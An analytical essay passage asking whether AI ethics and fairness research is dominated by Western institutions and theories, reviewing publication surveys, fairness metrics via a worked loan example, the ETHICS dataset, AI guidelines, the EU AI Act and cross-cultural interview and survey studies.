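Psychologists use the acronym WEIRD for people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, who make up most research samples but a small part of humanity. In *WEIRD FAccTs*, Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues (2023) asked how far the same is true of FAccT research. From the 416 papers published from 2018 to 2022, they kept the 128 that used data about people and for which they could determine how many participants there were and which countries they came from.

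Of these 128 papers, 108 (84%) used participants only from Western countries, which have less than 12% of the world's population. In 63% of the papers, all the participants were from the United States. Nine papers (7%) had only non-Western participants, and 11 (9%) had both.

Most of these "participants" never took part in the research. Of the 128 papers, 90 used only existing datasets, which anyone can download. Another 35 used only data their authors had collected themselves, for example through interviews and surveys, and three used both. The most popular dataset was Adult Income, a set of American survey records used in 23 papers. Next came COMPAS, used in 21, which contains records of American defendants whom a commercial program had scored for their risk of reoffending. German Credit, with data on 1,000 people, was used in 13.

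Septiandri and colleagues counted a dataset's participants again each time a paper used it, to show how heavily researchers rely on a few datasets. The totals therefore measure use, not the number of different people. German Credit describes only 1,000 people but was counted 13 times, so it contributes 13,000 participants, about 83% of Germany's total of 15,750.

The American total is 16.6 million, or 93.6% of all participants, largely because researchers reuse big datasets drawn from national surveys. The share of papers is a better measure of how often researchers study a country, since a huge dataset counts only once in each paper. Colombia has 472,000 participants, about 30 times as many as Germany, yet 20 papers used German data and no more than four used Colombian data.

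The 84% figure leaves out datasets whose participants Septiandri and colleagues could not assign to countries, including some collections of face photographs from several parts of the world. Including these might have lowered the exclusively Western share. Septiandri and colleagues also followed the political scientist Samuel Huntington's division of the world into civilisations, which does not count Latin America as Western, so a study in Buenos Aires would be non-Western even if it based every argument on Kant.

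More importantly, the survey does not cover the 190 of the 416 papers that used no dataset, a group that would include papers of pure moral philosophy. The 84% figure therefore leaves out many of the papers in which an author would be most likely to defend utilitarianism, Kantian ethics or an alternative.

The figure is high for computer science but not unusual for research on people. Septiandri and colleagues applied the same method to CHI, the main conference on how people use computers, and found that 76% of its papers had only Western participants. They also cite a well-known review of psychology, which found that 96% of samples came from WEIRD populations. They suggest that researchers add some diversity when they collect their own data. Papers that did so were slightly less Western, but the difference was not statistically significant.

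Reliance on a few datasets can narrow the questions that researchers ask, whatever ethical theory they favour. Researchers in other countries who use the COMPAS data, for example, are working on an American problem. Birhane and colleagues looked closely at papers that cite the news organisation ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS. Many of these papers try to make predictions of reoffending fairer, but most do not discuss why the American justice system treats some groups as more likely to offend, or whether better predictions would help those groups.

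### Where authors work

For *Whose fairness?* (2026), Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues collected 692 papers on bias in AI from several academic databases and FAccT's proceedings, nearly all published since 2015. The first author was at an American institution in 337 of these papers, or 48.7%. China came second with 51 and the United Kingdom third with 47, while India had 20.

They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every country produces the same number of papers and 1 if a single country produces them all. It was 0.78 across the 52 countries with at least one first author. Including the countries with none, for a total of about 195, raises it to about 0.94.

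The American share was highest in general fairness, at 58.3% of 319 papers. Chinese institutions provided 1.3% of first authors in this area, compared with 17.2% in research on language models. Researchers in medicine, language technology and other fields use the definitions of fairness and the methods for reducing bias that come from general fairness research. Shrestha and colleagues worry that this spreads assumptions from a few countries through the whole field. They acknowledge that their data do not show that methods developed in these countries work badly elsewhere. They searched mainly English-language databases in the Global North, so some of the imbalance reflects what those databases contain, but they doubt that a wider search would reverse the pattern.

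There are signs that research from the Global South is increasing. *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Lenders and Oloo, 2024) reviews 1,570 papers in computer science and law, including papers from FAccT and AIES. In earlier years, only about 5% had a first author at an institution in the Global South. For 2023, the review reports "an almost 20% uptick in contributions" from such institutions. This could mean that their share reached nearly 20%, or that their number of contributions grew by nearly 20%, a much smaller change. The review describes a gradual rebalancing, which fits the first reading better.

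China may also account for much of the increase. Lenders and Oloo follow a United Nations classification that puts all of Asia except Japan and Israel in the Global South. More papers from Beijing would therefore raise the Global South's share even if African and Latin American universities contributed no more than before. Radiya-Dixit and Christin interviewed 20 AI ethics scholars and practitioners for *Same Stereotypes, Different Term?* and found that people use "Global South" for anything from a set of regions to places with a colonial past. The size of any rise in the Global South's share depends on which definition a researcher picks.

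In the largest of these studies, *Distributive Epistemic Injustice in AI Ethics* (FAccT 2025), Abdullah Hasan Safir and colleagues analysed nearly 6,000 AI ethics publications from 1960 to 2024. Gates Cambridge, the scholarship programme that supports Safir, reports in *Global South voices ‘marginalised in AI Ethics’* (2025) that 44 of the top 50 institutions by research output were in Europe or North America, four in Australia and two in Asia. None was in Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa, or the Middle East and North Africa.

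A ranking of institutions can understate how many researchers a region has. Shrestha and colleagues found that researchers in India, Japan and Singapore appeared in the national totals but not among the leading institutions, because they were spread over many universities. But the national totals also show few authors in Africa and Latin America.

### Which countries the papers discuss

Safir and colleagues also write that only a small share of work in the field's leading journals and conferences deals with ethical problems outside the West. The education writer Stephen Downes quotes this claim on his website and accepts it, but asks in what field it has ever been false. He also doubts that people who publish in prestigious outlets have as much influence over AI as they think.

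Lenders and Oloo reviewed 1,570 papers on fairness and recorded every country or region named in a title or abstract. Eighty-two papers named the United States, 60 Europe, nine China, seven India and three Africa. About 40 of the 224 entries in their full table are for places in the Global South, which gives a rough estimate of at most 2.5% of the papers. However, at least 1,346 papers named no place. Some of these are purely mathematical, while others may be about the United States without naming it.

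One of the exceptions shows why location can matter. When the Covid-19 pandemic prevented students from sitting their A-level exams in 2020, an algorithm from the United Kingdom predicted their grades, including those of students in Bangladesh. It relied on mock exams, which Bangladeshi schools don't usually hold, so they had to set them in a hurry. It also used each school's past results, but many Bangladeshi schools had no digital records. For those schools, the algorithm used international averages, which were often lower than the schools' actual results. The designers misunderstood how schools in Bangladesh work, and they could have done so whether they were utilitarians, Kantians or followers of Ubuntu.

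### From affiliation to philosophy

Together, these surveys are strong evidence that Western institutions and data predominate in the field. Concluding that Western *theories* also predominate requires two further assumptions.

Using the surveys to infer where authors come from assumes that they work in their home country. The surveys record the address on the paper, not where an author grew up or studied. Septiandri and colleagues, for example, describe themselves as men from Indonesia, Cyprus, Iran and Italy, but a count of affiliations would list their paper as British.

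The other assumption is that people use the philosophy of the place they come from, but an American may use Ubuntu and an Indian may use Rawls. The surveys would count *Decolonial AI Alignment*, an AIES paper based on Hindu thought, as American because its author, Kush Varshney, works for IBM in the United States. Septiandri and colleagues' paper shows the reverse. Three of its four authors come from outside Western Europe and North America, yet it takes its definition of "Western" from Huntington, an American.

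Affiliation is still some evidence of which philosophy an author uses, because most people use the theories they were taught, and Birhane and colleagues point out that universities have few instructors in less commonly taught philosophies. How strong that evidence is depends on how much more often authors outside the West use non-Western theories, which nobody has measured. Suppose that 80 of every 100 papers come from Western institutions and that 5% of those 80, or four papers, draw on a non-Western tradition. If 5% of the other 20 papers do too, the total is five, and it would stay at five if the share of papers from outside the West doubled. If half of the other 20 do, the total is 14, and doubling that share would raise it to 23. Recruiting more authors from Africa and Asia would therefore change the theories the field uses a great deal in the second case but not at all in the first.

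### What a direct test would code

A direct test would record each paper's ethical tradition separately from its authors' affiliations, then compare the two. Coders would need to read the full text, because abstracts often omit moral assumptions. They would record every theory, thinker or tradition a paper names, Western or not, and include papers that name none in the total.

The coders would also have to record whether each paper relies on a theory, mentions it in passing or rejects it. Birhane and colleagues mention both deontology and consequentialism, but only to criticise them. A keyword search would wrongly count their paper as evidence that these theories dominate.

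Unstated assumptions are harder to code. The coders could agree in advance on a few specific questions, such as whether a paper treats consent as a matter for individuals alone or also for communities. People trained in different traditions should answer these questions independently, since two Kantians might agree on every answer and overlook the same thing.

A random sample of 400 papers would be enough to estimate the share that relies on utilitarianism or deontology. If the true share were 5%, the estimate would usually be within about two percentage points of it. Studying rarer traditions would require searching the whole collection, since a tradition that appears in 1% of papers would turn up only about four times in the sample.

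Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have published an annotated list of papers that could be used for such a test. They used a language model to classify the full texts by how far AI ethics and AI safety researchers engage with each other's ideas. A similar method could sort papers by ethical tradition, but people would have to check the results carefully. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 of the model's classifications, the initial agreement scores were only 0.48 and 0.38. The scores rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the two had read the model's reasons and changed some of their own answers, so the later scores do not measure independent agreement. Sorting papers by ethical tradition would probably be at least as difficult, since it involves deciding whether an author relies on Kant or merely mentions him.

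## Ethical theories in fairness measures, test datasets and official principles

Researchers who never mention Bentham or Kant may still build a moral theory into a formula, a dataset or a list of principles.

### An invented case: 200 loan applications

A fairness measure is a statistic that researchers use to check whether a system treats groups of people equally. In an invented example, a lender gains 1 unit from each repaid loan and loses 2 units on each default. Of the 100 applicants in group A, 50 have a 90% chance of repaying and 50 have a 60% chance. Of the 100 applicants in group B, 20 have a 90% chance and 80 have a 60% chance.

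A loan to someone in the 90% band has an expected gain of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 units. A loan to someone in the 60% band has an expected loss of 0.2 units, since 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2. A lender who wants the highest profit therefore lends only to the 70 people in the 90% bands and expects to gain 49 units.

This policy serves the reliable borrowers in the two groups very unequally. If everyone received a loan, about 75 people in group A and 66 in group B would repay. The lender lends to 45 of the 75 (60%) but only 18 of the 66 (27%). The standard that researchers call "equal opportunity" requires these two percentages to be the same. The cheapest way to meet it is to raise group B's figure to 60% by lending to 21.6 more people who would repay. Only 60% of the remaining applicants in group B would repay, so this takes 36 more loans. Each loses 0.2 units on average, so the total falls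 by 7.2 to 41.8.

Demographic parity instead requires the lender to approve the same share of each group. The lender could achieve this by approving 30 more loans in group B, for a total of 43.

| Lender's rule | Loans to A | Loans to B | A's repayers reached | B's repayers reached | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest profit | 50 | 20 | 60% | 27% | 49 |
| Demographic parity | 50 | 50 | 60% | 55% | 43 |
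| Equal opportunity | 50 | 56 | 60% | 60% | 41.8 |
| Lend to everyone | 100 | 100 | 100% | 100% | 23 |

A lender who maximizes profit adds up gains and losses without regard to group, as a utilitarian would, but a utilitarian would count well-being rather than profit and would include the borrowers. Suppose that a borrower gains 1 unit from a loan she repays and loses 0.5 from a default. A loan in the 60% band then benefits the borrower by 0.4 units on average, which is more than the lender's loss of 0.2, so a utilitarian would lend to all 200 applicants. If the borrower instead lost 2 units from a default, perhaps because she lost her home, these loans would on average harm both sides, and the utilitarian would make only the original 70.

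Equal opportunity and demographic parity can both lower the total, and a utilitarian would accept that only if the equality had good effects of its own. They aren't obviously Kantian either. Kant's tests concern a person's plan and the treatment of each individual, and neither involves comparing rates between groups. A Kantian might object to the equal-opportunity policy, under which the lender accepts 36 of the 80 people in group B with a 60% chance of repaying but none of the 50 in group A with the same chance.

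Egalitarian political philosophy is a closer match. Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity requires that people with the same talents and the same willingness to use them have similar prospects, whatever class they come from. The equal-opportunity measure looks like a version of this principle for lenders, with loan repayment in place of talent and the group in place of class. But Rawls was writing about a society's main institutions, not one bank's policy. The two percentages also don't show whether a lending policy benefits the worst-off, which was another of his requirements.

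### Are fairness measures mainly utilitarian?

Mougan and Brand (2023) argue in *Kantian Deontology Meets AI Alignment* that fairness measures rely mainly on utilitarianism and that Kantian ethics should balance it. They start from the distinction in American employment law between disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination, and disparate impact, which is the harm that a seemingly neutral practice does to a protected group. They match disparate treatment with measures that use only a system's decisions, such as demographic parity. They match disparate impact with measures, such as equal opportunity, that depend on the gaps between the system's predictions and what people actually do.

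Mougan and Brand treat a system's errors as consequences, so they class error-based fairness measures as utilitarian. They consider the other measures closer to deontology because those concern the system's conduct. They find that 12 of the 14 measures they survey for fairness between groups rely on errors, and conclude that the field focuses disproportionately on utilitarian measures.

The count is clear enough, but the labels are doubtful. All the major ethical theories take some account of consequences. A utilitarian adds them up, whereas equal opportunity compares them between groups and can require a lower total, as in the loan example. A lender who maximizes profit within the limits of equal opportunity accepts a constraint on maximizing a total. Deontologists are the philosophers best known for defending such constraints, so on that reading equal opportunity would count as deontological.

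The legal half of the argument has a similar weakness. American regulators commonly look for disparate impact by comparing the rates at which employers select people from different groups, and demographic parity uses the same comparison. If disparate impact is a utilitarian idea, demographic parity should be utilitarian too. Mougan and Brand instead connect it with Kant's humanity test, because they argue that a decision should not depend on features nobody chooses, such as ethnicity. Elsewhere in the paper they warn against being content with a "decision quota" and give demographic parity as the example.

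They also place individual fairness, the standard that a system should treat similar people similarly, on the Kantian side. In the loan example it conflicts with demographic parity, because to achieve parity the lender would accept 30 of the 80 people in group B's 60% band and nobody in group A's. The lender could satisfy both standards by lending to everyone, but this would also satisfy equal opportunity, which is supposed to be utilitarian.

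Mougan and Brand's practical argument is better. To calculate equal opportunity, the lender has to know how many rejected applicants would have repaid, which it can't observe without lending to them. Demographic parity requires only the lender's own decisions. This is a good reason to prefer demographic parity when data are scarce, and a utilitarian could accept it as readily as a Kantian.

Mougan and Brand's main case comes from a 2021 investigation by the news organisation The Markup, which found that American lenders were 40–80% more likely to refuse mortgages to applicants from racial minorities. One Black couple in North Carolina had high credit scores and savings well above the required deposit, but were refused because one of them was a contract worker. Mougan and Brand argue that respect for the couple requires looking at all their circumstances. Their argument is recognisably Kantian,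 but it supports a careful review of each application more than it supports any of the 14 measures. A lender could achieve demographic parity by approving other Black applicants and still refuse this couple.

Other researchers classify the measures differently. *Fairness in Agreement With European Values* (2022) places Rawls's veil of ignorance under deontology but notes that a similar aim becomes consequentialist when one treats the welfare of the worst-off as an outcome to maximise. It describes only a few recent works as deontological, mainly because they deal with the fairness of the decision-making process. McKinlay and colleagues likewise report that consequentialism and utilitarianism have thrived in machine learning. This is plausible for methods in which a system maximises a score, but for fairness measures the evidence so far is a classification that other philosophers could reasonably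 reverse.

### Discrimination law and the choice of groups

Historically, fairness measures appear to draw on law at least as much as on moral philosophy. According to *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021), researchers have been trying to turn American anti-discrimination law into statistical measures since the late 1960s. The paper also notes that scholars have linked algorithmic fairness to the Western ideas of egalitarianism, consequentialism, duty-based justice and Rawls's theory of distribution. These four ideas differ so much that it is hard to argue that one theory dominates, but all of them are familiar from Western universities.

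The claim that fairness research is Western is therefore easier to support than the claim that it is utilitarian. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) cites an earlier survey that found Western researchers developed most definitions of fairness. These definitions spread easily because software packages such as Aequitas and FairLearn let any developer calculate them.

*How Fair is Software Fairness Testing?* (2026) goes further, arguing that evaluators apply Western ideas of equity, harm and demographic groups while presenting the results as universal progress. This claim is about the content of the measures, so evidence of where their inventors worked is not enough to support it. The arithmetic in the loan example would be the same if group A were a dominant caste in India and group B were Dalits, the people at the bottom of the caste order. A researcher in Delhi could use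 the equal opportunity measure to expose caste discrimination.

The argument is stronger when it is about the choices people make before they calculate anything. Someone has to decide which groups to compare, and a developer who copies American categories of race may never check for caste. *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness* gives the example of the Fitzpatrick scale, which researchers often use to compare how well systems work across skin colours, although it was designed to classify skin's sensitivity to ultraviolet light. The paper also cites B. R. Ambedkar, the leader of India's anti-caste movement, as the source of an idea of social justice distinct from Rawls's.

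Measures for systems that generate text raise the same problem. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) bases its proposal on "fair equality of chances", an egalitarian idea that requires the user to say which factors are morally arbitrary. It observes that many tests apply US norms even though they are meant for English speakers everywhere. Marked Personas, an existing measure that detects stereotypes, works only if the user can name a "dominant" group for comparison, and in some societies it is unclear which group that is.

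The loan measures also assume that applicants are individuals. If 20 villagers borrowed together and shared responsibility for the debt, they would have a single repayment record. A lender could compare such groups with each other, but equal opportunity between individual members would have no clear meaning. This assumption comes from the way banks usually lend and can be explained without Bentham's or Kant's ethics.

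### The ETHICS dataset

Some dataset makers name ethical theories openly, unlike the makers of most fairness measures. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples in five categories for testing whether language models can predict ordinary moral judgements.

| Category | Examples | What the model has to predict |
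|---|---|---|
| Justice | 26,547 | Whether a reason for unequal treatment, or a claim that someone deserves something, is reasonable |
| Virtue ethics | 38,000 | Whether a character trait fits a person's behaviour |
| Deontology | 25,296 | Whether an excuse for refusing a request, or a supposed duty of a role, is reasonable |
| Utilitarianism | 22,818 | Which of two situations is more pleasant |
| Commonsense morality | 21,759 | Whether the narrator clearly did something wrong |

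In one deontology example, the narrator is a high-school teacher, whose reasonable duties include giving students feedback but not cooking their dinner. In a utilitarian example, the model should rank eating an apple that turns out to be sour above eating a laundry capsule.

Online workers in the United States, Canada and Britain wrote most of the examples, and about 11,000 longer stories came from the website Reddit. For the utilitarian category, the workers ranked situations as a typical person from the United States would. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledged that including more languages and countries was an important problem for future work. They defended their choice of theories by saying that the theories contain wisdom from several cultures over hundreds or thousands of years, and they traced utilitarianism to Mozi as well as to the Scottish-Irish philosopher Francis Hutcheson. But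 there is no category for Confucian, Buddhist or African ethics.

Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024) point out in *Is ETHICS about ethics?* that the dataset is also a poor test of the theories it does name. A model that recognises a teacher's duties could fit either rule utilitarianism or deontology, like the rule-following machines that Tolmeijer and colleagues describe, and the examples don't cover the reasons for the rules. Every major theory also addresses character, so naming the right virtue doesn't show that a model is applying virtue ethics. Among utilitarians, only hedonists equate well-being with pleasantness.

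The two critics, who trained as academic philosophers, also relabelled 100 random examples from each of the virtue, deontology and utilitarianism categories. They disagreed with the original answer in 19% of the utilitarian pairs. They judged that 17% of the utilitarian examples and 8% of the deontological ones lacked necessary context. In another 18% of the deontological examples, a model could find the answer using only information about what is physically impossible.

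With samples of this size, the true rate of disagreement could easily be 12% or 27%. The workers may also have been right where the philosophers disagreed with them, because the task was to say what a typical American would find more pleasant, and training in ethics gives no special authority on that. The objection to the design of the categories is more serious and doesn't depend on these percentages.

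Hendrycks and colleagues made it even harder to tell the theories apart by removing examples on which the workers disagreed and avoiding divisive subjects such as mercy killing. This was sensible for a test with right and wrong answers, but it left out many of the cases in which a utilitarian and a Kantian, or a Kantian and a Confucian, would disagree. Some of the remaining examples would fit other traditions at least as well. Duties that come with a role, like the teacher's, are central to Confucian ethics and play a much smaller part in Kant's two tests.

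Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin describe ETHICS as probably the most-cited dataset of its kind. The dataset is good evidence that a well-known team divided morality into Western categories and used North American and British judgements as the standard. But a model could get a perfect score on it without reasoning as either a utilitarian or a Kantian. The critics suggest a more promising starting point, a moral psychology questionnaire that its makers checked in countries outside the West.

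### Principles in official guidelines

Governments, companies and professional bodies have published hundreds of documents on how people should develop and use AI. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 84 of them and grouped their recommendations under 11 principles:

| Principle | Documents (of 84) |
|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 |
| Justice and fairness | 68 |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 |
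| Responsibility | 60 |
| Privacy | 47 |
| Beneficence (doing good) | 41 |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 |
| Trust | 28 |
| Sustainability | 14 |
| Dignity | 13 |
| Solidarity | 6 |

The United States and the United Kingdom together issued 34 of the 84 documents, or 40%. Eight came from Asian countries, four of them from Japan and none from China. No African or South American country had issued one of its own, though some international bodies with members there had. Part of the gap comes from the search, which covered documents in English, German, French, Italian and Greek.

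*Worldwide AI Ethics* (2022), a later and larger review by Corrêa and colleagues, covers 200 documents from 37 countries. Of these, 29% came from the United States, 12% from the United Kingdom and 5.5% from China. Language limited this search as well, so the true Chinese share is probably higher.

These figures describe who wrote the guidelines, but the principles are harder to assign to a theory. Dignity and autonomy are important to Kantians, and beneficence to utilitarians, but all three are less common in the guidelines than transparency, which belongs to no particular theory. According to Jobin and colleagues, the guidelines mostly recommend transparency to reduce harm and improve AI. Some recommend it for legal reasons or to encourage trust, and a few connect it with democracy.

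Jobin and colleagues also found that documents naming the same principles differed on how to interpret each one, why it mattered, whom it applied to and how to put it into practice. For example, some called for larger and more diverse datasets to reduce bias, which can conflict with giving people more control over their own data. The review did not examine mathematical measures of fairness, so it cannot support a claim that such measures are utilitarian or Western.

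Medicine is the clearest source for the form of these lists. Beauchamp and Childress's four principles of biomedical ethics are respect for autonomy, non-maleficence, beneficence and justice, and all four appear in the table above. *Worldwide AI Ethics* traces beneficence and non-maleficence in AI guidelines to medical ethics and bioethics. It describes most of the documents as a kind of "principlism", an approach that reasons from a short list of principles without first choosing a single theory to justify them. Beauchamp and Childress agreed on their four principles even though Beauchamp leaned towards rule utilitarianism and Childress towards deontology.

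Scholars have nevertheless tried to match the guidelines to a single theory. The philosopher Thilo Hagendorff argues that AI guidelines are typically deontological in form, because they set out fixed principles for developers to follow. Aline Franzke, as McKinlay and colleagues report, claims that utilitarian values pervade AI governance. Both can be partly right, since a committee may weigh costs and benefits and then write its conclusions as duties.

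Governments outside the West also write AI principles. UNESCO's 193 member states, most of them non-Western, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. Many of the Recommendation's principles are familiar, such as fairness, privacy, transparency and human oversight. But its four basic values also include the flourishing of the environment and "living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies", and it states that every human being belongs to a greater whole. Followers of Ubuntu could readily accept these ideas, as could many Catholics and socialists, and neither utilitarianism nor Kant's ethics is their obvious source.

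Human rights and dignity come first in UNESCO's list of values. Critics may reply that these ideas are Western in origin, which is also disputed. The committee that drafted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in the late 1940s included the Chinese philosopher P. C. Chang and the Lebanese philosopher Charles Malik, and Chang argued for wording that did not depend on any one tradition.

### The EU AI Act compared with three theories

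The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, is legally binding. Albayrakoglu and Aydin (2026), in *Semantic Alignment Between Normative Theories of Ethics and the European Union*, used language models to compare its wording with the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entries on virtue ethics, deontology and consequentialism. They removed passages about the other theories from each entry, and split the Act into its preamble (883 sentences) and its provisions (1,652 sentences).

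Albayrakoglu and Aydin used eight models to turn each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then averaged the vectors for each text and scored the angle between the averages, with 1 meaning that two averages point in the same direction and 0 that they are at right angles. With SBERT, one of the models, the preamble scored 0.440 for deontology, 0.361 for consequentialism and 0.351 for virtue ethics. Deontology scored highest for both parts of the Act in all eight models. It also scored highest when the researchers compared the texts in smaller pieces, although consequentialism and virtue ethics sometimes changed places.

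The result is consistent, but what it measures is unclear. Laws and encyclopedia accounts of deontology both consist largely of obligations, permissions and prohibitions, so a regulation on fishing licences might well get the same ranking. Albayrakoglu and Aydin raise this problem themselves and recommend comparing the Act with a large set of other laws. The three encyclopedia entries were also much more similar to each other than to the Act. With SBERT, even the least similar pair of entries scored 0.765.

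All three theories in the comparison are Western, so it did not test deontology against Confucian, Islamic or African ethics. This limits what it can show about Western dominance, and most of the reviews that count theories have the same limit.

The history of the Act is more informative than the similarity scores. The Act bans certain uses of AI whatever their benefits, which is how deontologists think about wrongs such as torture. An expert group that advised the European Commission had earlier proposed four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Three of these closely resemble principles of biomedical ethics, but the group derived them from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter's first article declares human dignity inviolable, and Kant strongly influenced the modern idea of dignity.

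The Commission also compared the expected costs and benefits of several policies before it proposed the Act, and it chose to put the heaviest requirements on high-risk systems. This is closer to consequentialism. Albayrakoglu and Aydin report that legal scholars describe the Act as a hybrid that pursues rights-based aims by managing risk. Both of the theories that Barrett and colleagues name have therefore influenced the Act, and the record of how lawmakers wrote it is better evidence of this than its vocabulary.

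### Companies' rules for their models

AI companies publish rules for how their models should behave. Anthropic's first constitution for its model Claude, published in May 2023, took some of its principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and others from Apple's terms of service. It also included instructions to choose answers that people outside the West would be less likely to find offensive. Such instructions can change the tone of an answer, but they don't give Claude a non-Western theory to reason with.

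The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 relies more on the language of character, as virtue ethics does, and expresses the hope that Claude will be a good, wise and virtuous agent. It also includes a few absolute prohibitions, for example on helping anyone to make weapons capable of mass casualties. These resemble deontological rules in form, since they limit Claude's own actions and do not require it to prevent such weapons by any available means.

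OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024 for the models behind ChatGPT, is organised around a ranking of instructions. OpenAI's rules come before those of the businesses that build products on its models, which usually come before the user's. A company could adopt this ranking for utilitarian, Kantian or purely commercial reasons.

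## What interviews and surveys across countries show

Formulas and guidelines reflect the choices of the people who wrote them, so researchers have to ask people in different countries what words such as "fairness" and "privacy" mean to them. The studies in this section didn't ask about utilitarianism or deontology, so they can test the claim of Western dominance only indirectly. If people outside the West understand the values in AI guidelines differently from the people who wrote them, the guidelines may contain unstated Western assumptions.

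### Fourteen experts and five values

For *Lost in Translation*, Oguine, Oguine and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had worked on AI and knew a particular culture well. They found 62, of whom 17 agreed to take part and 14 completed an interview. Three of the 14 were from Bangladesh, two each from New Zealand and Nigeria, and one each from France, Ghana, Jamaica, Kenya, Mexico, the United States and Zambia. In video calls of 45 to 60 minutes, the interviewers asked each expert to define bias, explainability, fairness, transparency and privacy "based on your cultural context".

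The experts accepted all five values but often defined them differently from international guidelines. They described privacy as something that families and communities manage together, and one expert complained that privacy laws recognise only the individual. They wanted transparency mainly so that people could question a decision and trace where it came from. For example, some farmers became reluctant to share their data because nobody could explain how an AI tool predicted rain. On fairness, the experts cared more about who can use a system and who is represented in its data than about equal results. Most saw bias as both a gap in the data and the imposition of outside values.

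The interviews show that these readings exist, but not how common they are. Oguine and colleagues don't report how many of the 14 interviewees held each view. Even if 7 had described privacy as collective, and the 14 were a random sample of such experts, the true share could be anywhere from about 23% to 77%. The sample was not random, and they say that the interviewees do not represent their cultures.

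The wording of the question may also have exaggerated the differences, since someone asked to define privacy for their own culture will look for what is distinctive about it. The paper quotes neither the American nor the French interviewee on the five values, so readers can't tell whether those two would have said the same. An American without broadband might well agree that a system is unfair if people cannot use it.

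The evidence on privacy is especially thin. Both quotations about collective privacy come from the same interviewee, who describes Māori culture but appears in the paper's table under Bangladesh. Either the label is wrong or the interviewee was describing a culture other than their own.

### Assumptions that failed in India

*Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* draws on 36 interviews with researchers, activists and lawyers who work with marginalised Indian communities, and on an analysis of AI systems and policies in India. Eleven interviewees were computer or information scientists, nine were activists and six worked in law or public policy. Twenty-four of the 36 lived in India and most of the others in the United States. The interviewees described several assumptions of American fairness research that do not hold in India.

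One assumption is that each record in a dataset describes one person. Many apps in India identify users by their phone numbers, but women often borrow phones from relatives. A single account can therefore mix the behaviour of several people, and a comparison of men and women based on such accounts would be wrong.

American researchers also have well-studied proxies for the groups they want to protect. A postcode can reveal a person's race in the United States because segregation left many neighbourhoods fairly racially uniform. In India, slums and expensive houses often share a postcode, but a surname can reveal a person's caste or religion, so a developer who followed American practice might remove postcodes and leave surnames in the data.

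The third assumption is that people can complain and get a response. One interviewee described a blind passenger who ordered a ride and wanted to pay electronically. The driver insisted on cash, then left, and the passenger had no way to report it.

These examples concern facts about phones, housing and customer service, and a utilitarian who knew those facts would want to change the fairness tests as much as anyone else would. The interviewees came closer to a disagreement about justice when they discussed reservations, which are India's constitutional quotas for Dalits, Indigenous peoples and other disadvantaged groups. Nearly all the interviewees brought up reservations as a way to make algorithms fair, whereas the US Supreme Court has banned various quotas. But this is a difference between two countries' laws, and people in both countries disagree about quotas.

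The paper also cites a fairness experiment with children in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. In all seven countries, children came to dislike receiving less than another child. Children in the West were more likely to also dislike receiving more. This is more direct evidence of a moral difference because the experimenters gave the children similar choices, though those choices were about sharing between two children, not about AI.

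### Philosophy or infrastructure?

Researchers in different regions use different words to discuss AI ethics. In *Ordinary Ethics of Governing AI*, Singh (2024) contrasts the vocabulary of the global north, such as bias, transparency and explainability, with that of scholars in and from the global south, who write about dignity, labour, extraction, colonialism and solidarity. The latter terms describe what it is like to live with AI tools rather than how to design them.

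Singh's cases suggest that much of the difference comes from people's circumstances. In Kenya, many citizens living near refugee camps registered as refugees to get food aid, education or medical care. The United Nations refugee agency fingerprinted some of them as children and later shared its database with the Kenyan government. When they applied for identity cards as adults, the government refused because their fingerprints were in the database. About 40,000 Kenyans were in it, and the law had no procedure for correcting the error. Some had to go to court to get their cards.

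Australia had a similar failure. Between 2016 and 2020, a government system known as Robodebt miscalculated the incomes of people on social security and sent them automated demands for money they didn't owe. After a class action, the government refunded or cancelled debts worth 1.8 billion Australian dollars for 443,000 people. Kenyans and Australians both complained that a computer had misclassified them and that they could not easily get anyone to correct the error. A demand for redress is therefore poor evidence that someone holds a non-Western ethical theory.

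Distrust of companies could also explain some of the complaints Oguine and colleagues heard. Their interviewees said that technology firms took data without consent and underpaid the people who label data and screen violent content. Workers in Europe and the United States make similar complaints.

Collective privacy is more likely to reflect a difference in moral outlook, but it could also result from shared phones and crowded homes. Researchers could test this by asking people whether a family should still decide together about its data if each member had a private phone and legal protection, but none of these studies did. If most people said yes, living conditions would be a less likely explanation.

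### Eleven principles in four countries

Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, ran a choice experiment with 829 people: 246 in the United States, 228 in Germany, 205 in China and 150 in Australia. Each participant imagined a medical treatment, a loan application or a university course, and then chose 11 times between two AI systems. Each system had four principles from the 11 that Jobin and colleagues found in official guidelines. Privacy was the most popular principle overall, followed by justice and fairness, and then transparency. Solidarity was the least popular.

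The table shows how likely people were to choose a system with a given principle over an otherwise identical system that had solidarity instead. The country figures combine the overall averages with the national differences that Carroll and colleagues report.

| Principle | All | United States | Germany | Australia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 56% | 56% | 56% | 60% | 51% |
| Justice and fairness | 54% | 55% | 56% | 55% | 52% |
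| Transparency | 54% | 53% | 55% | 56% | 52% |
| Non-maleficence | 54% | 51% | 55% | 59% | 49% |

(The paper's own totals for China are somewhat different, apparently because they add China's differences to the German figures instead of the average.)

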